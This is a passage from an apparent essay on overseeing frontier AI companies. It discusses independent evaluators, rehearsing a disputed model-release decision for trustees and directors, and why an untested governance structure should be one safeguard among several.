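A security writer's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reported the failure, which is the opposite of what Gadinis fears, but the company took eleven months to notice it.

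But all four companies Gadinis chose as examples had outside auditors. Enron's auditor earned large consulting fees from the company it was checking, and it missed or tolerated the fraud. An evaluator's independence therefore depends on how it is hired, paid and dismissed. METR removes one pressure by refusing payment, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to admit. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic could use this control to choose a lenient evaluator, though METR's criticisms suggest that it has not done so yet.

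Secrecy is a harder problem because an evaluator needs access to the company's most valuable secrets, and the more it sees, the less it can publish. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain, but the public still can't fully check the findings. Few people can do this work, and some of them will want jobs at the laboratories they examine.

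A further objection is that an evaluator has no power. An accurate report on a dangerous model changes nothing unless somebody acts on it, and measuring the speed of research reveals little about whether trustees would defy a chief executive. The objection is fair, but the evaluator would be more useful if the Trust hired it for a fixed term, with the money set aside in advance, and received each report at the same time as management. The trustees would then have the independent source of information they now lack, and outsiders could log whether they did anything after a bad report.

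### Rehearsing a refusal

Trustees and directors can also rehearse their oversight, with an organiser giving them a realistic crisis and making them decide under time pressure. Emergency services and banks routinely run such exercises. At a frontier developer, a rehearsal might go like this.

On Friday morning the directors receive a summary recommending that the company release a finished model on Monday. A rival is about to launch a similar one, and a month's delay would cost $2 billion. An appendix mentions that one test of whether the model could help with biological weapons gave an ambiguous result. The directors have 48 hours to find the appendix, get the raw data, reach somebody who will explain it without the chief executive present, and vote. If they vote to delay, the organiser of the exercise adds that a senior researcher is threatening to resign, a large investor is calling, and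 a journalist has the story. The directors must then decide who tells the engineers to stop and what the company will tell its staff within the hour.

An exercise like this can show whether enough directors can be reached by phone at a weekend, how long the raw data take to arrive, and whether anyone knows who can stop the release. It can also reveal legal problems that were missed when the documents were read, such as two documents that give the final decision to different people. It would probably have shown OpenAI's directors in 2023 that they needed to prepare a statement for employees before dismissing Sam Altman.

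Courage is much harder to rehearse, because nobody in an exercise loses money, friends or a career, and people tend to behave admirably when they know they are being watched. Overseers who give way even in a rehearsal have a serious weakness, but standing firm in one shows only that they know what it would involve. Management may also make the scenario too easy, so the overseers or an outsider should choose the scenario.

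An observer should look for changes made after an exercise, such as a new information right or a named deputy, because even a good rehearsal is wasted if nobody acts on it. In July 2004, American officials spent several days simulating a hurricane striking New Orleans. The exercise predicted severe flooding and a difficult evacuation, but much of the follow-up planning was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina arrived thirteen months later.

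No AI company is publicly known to have put its trustees, nonprofit directors or safety committee through a disputed release decision. Anthropic's lawyers attacked the Trust's design on paper before the launch, but that tested the drafting, not the people who now hold the power. A company could run a rehearsal within weeks and publish the date, the type of scenario and the changes it made without revealing secrets. Overseers can also run a smaller check without management's help by asking, unannounced, for the raw results of one test and timing the reply.

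### If the first real test is a catastrophe

Collecting this evidence may take too long. If visible conflicts arise in one year out of ten, there is about a 35% chance that a decade will pass without any. The first serious conflict might concern a model that helps somebody kill a great many people, and by then it would be too late to learn that the overseers were timid. Faster progress makes the problem worse. If METR's estimate is right, a yearly review of Anthropic now covers about as much model improvement as a two-year review would have before.

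Looking at smaller conflicts and tying reviews to events partly answers this objection. Overseers who can't get a test result in an ordinary month will not get it in a crisis, and outsiders can find that out before a crisis occurs. The log should come up for review before each major new model as well as once a year. But part of the objection still stands, because small conflicts put little pressure on anyone. They can reveal weak oversight, but no amount of early evidence can show that overseers would hold firm when the stakes are highest.

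The sensible response is to treat an untested structure as one safeguard among several, and never as a reason to drop another. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a company is about to cause a disaster, and a 50% chance that its overseers would stop it, which reduces the yearly risk to 0.5%. A law requiring outside tests that would catch 70% of such cases would reduce the risk to 0.3% on its own, and to 0.15% combined with the overseers if the two safeguards fail independently. A government that decided against the law because a trust already oversaw the company would leave the risk more than three times as high as it would be with both.

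How much to rely on the structure also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. An investor who trusted the overseers too much can sell the shares, and an employee can leave. A regulator deciding whether to exempt a company from testing has no comparable remedy, so it should ask for much stronger evidence.

Founders can earn some credit for such a structure before a crisis, based on what outsiders can check. Without that credit, they may object that they have little reason to adopt the structure. Before it trains its next model, a company could publish its agreements in full, fill the empty seats, send test results to the overseers automatically and hold a rehearsal.
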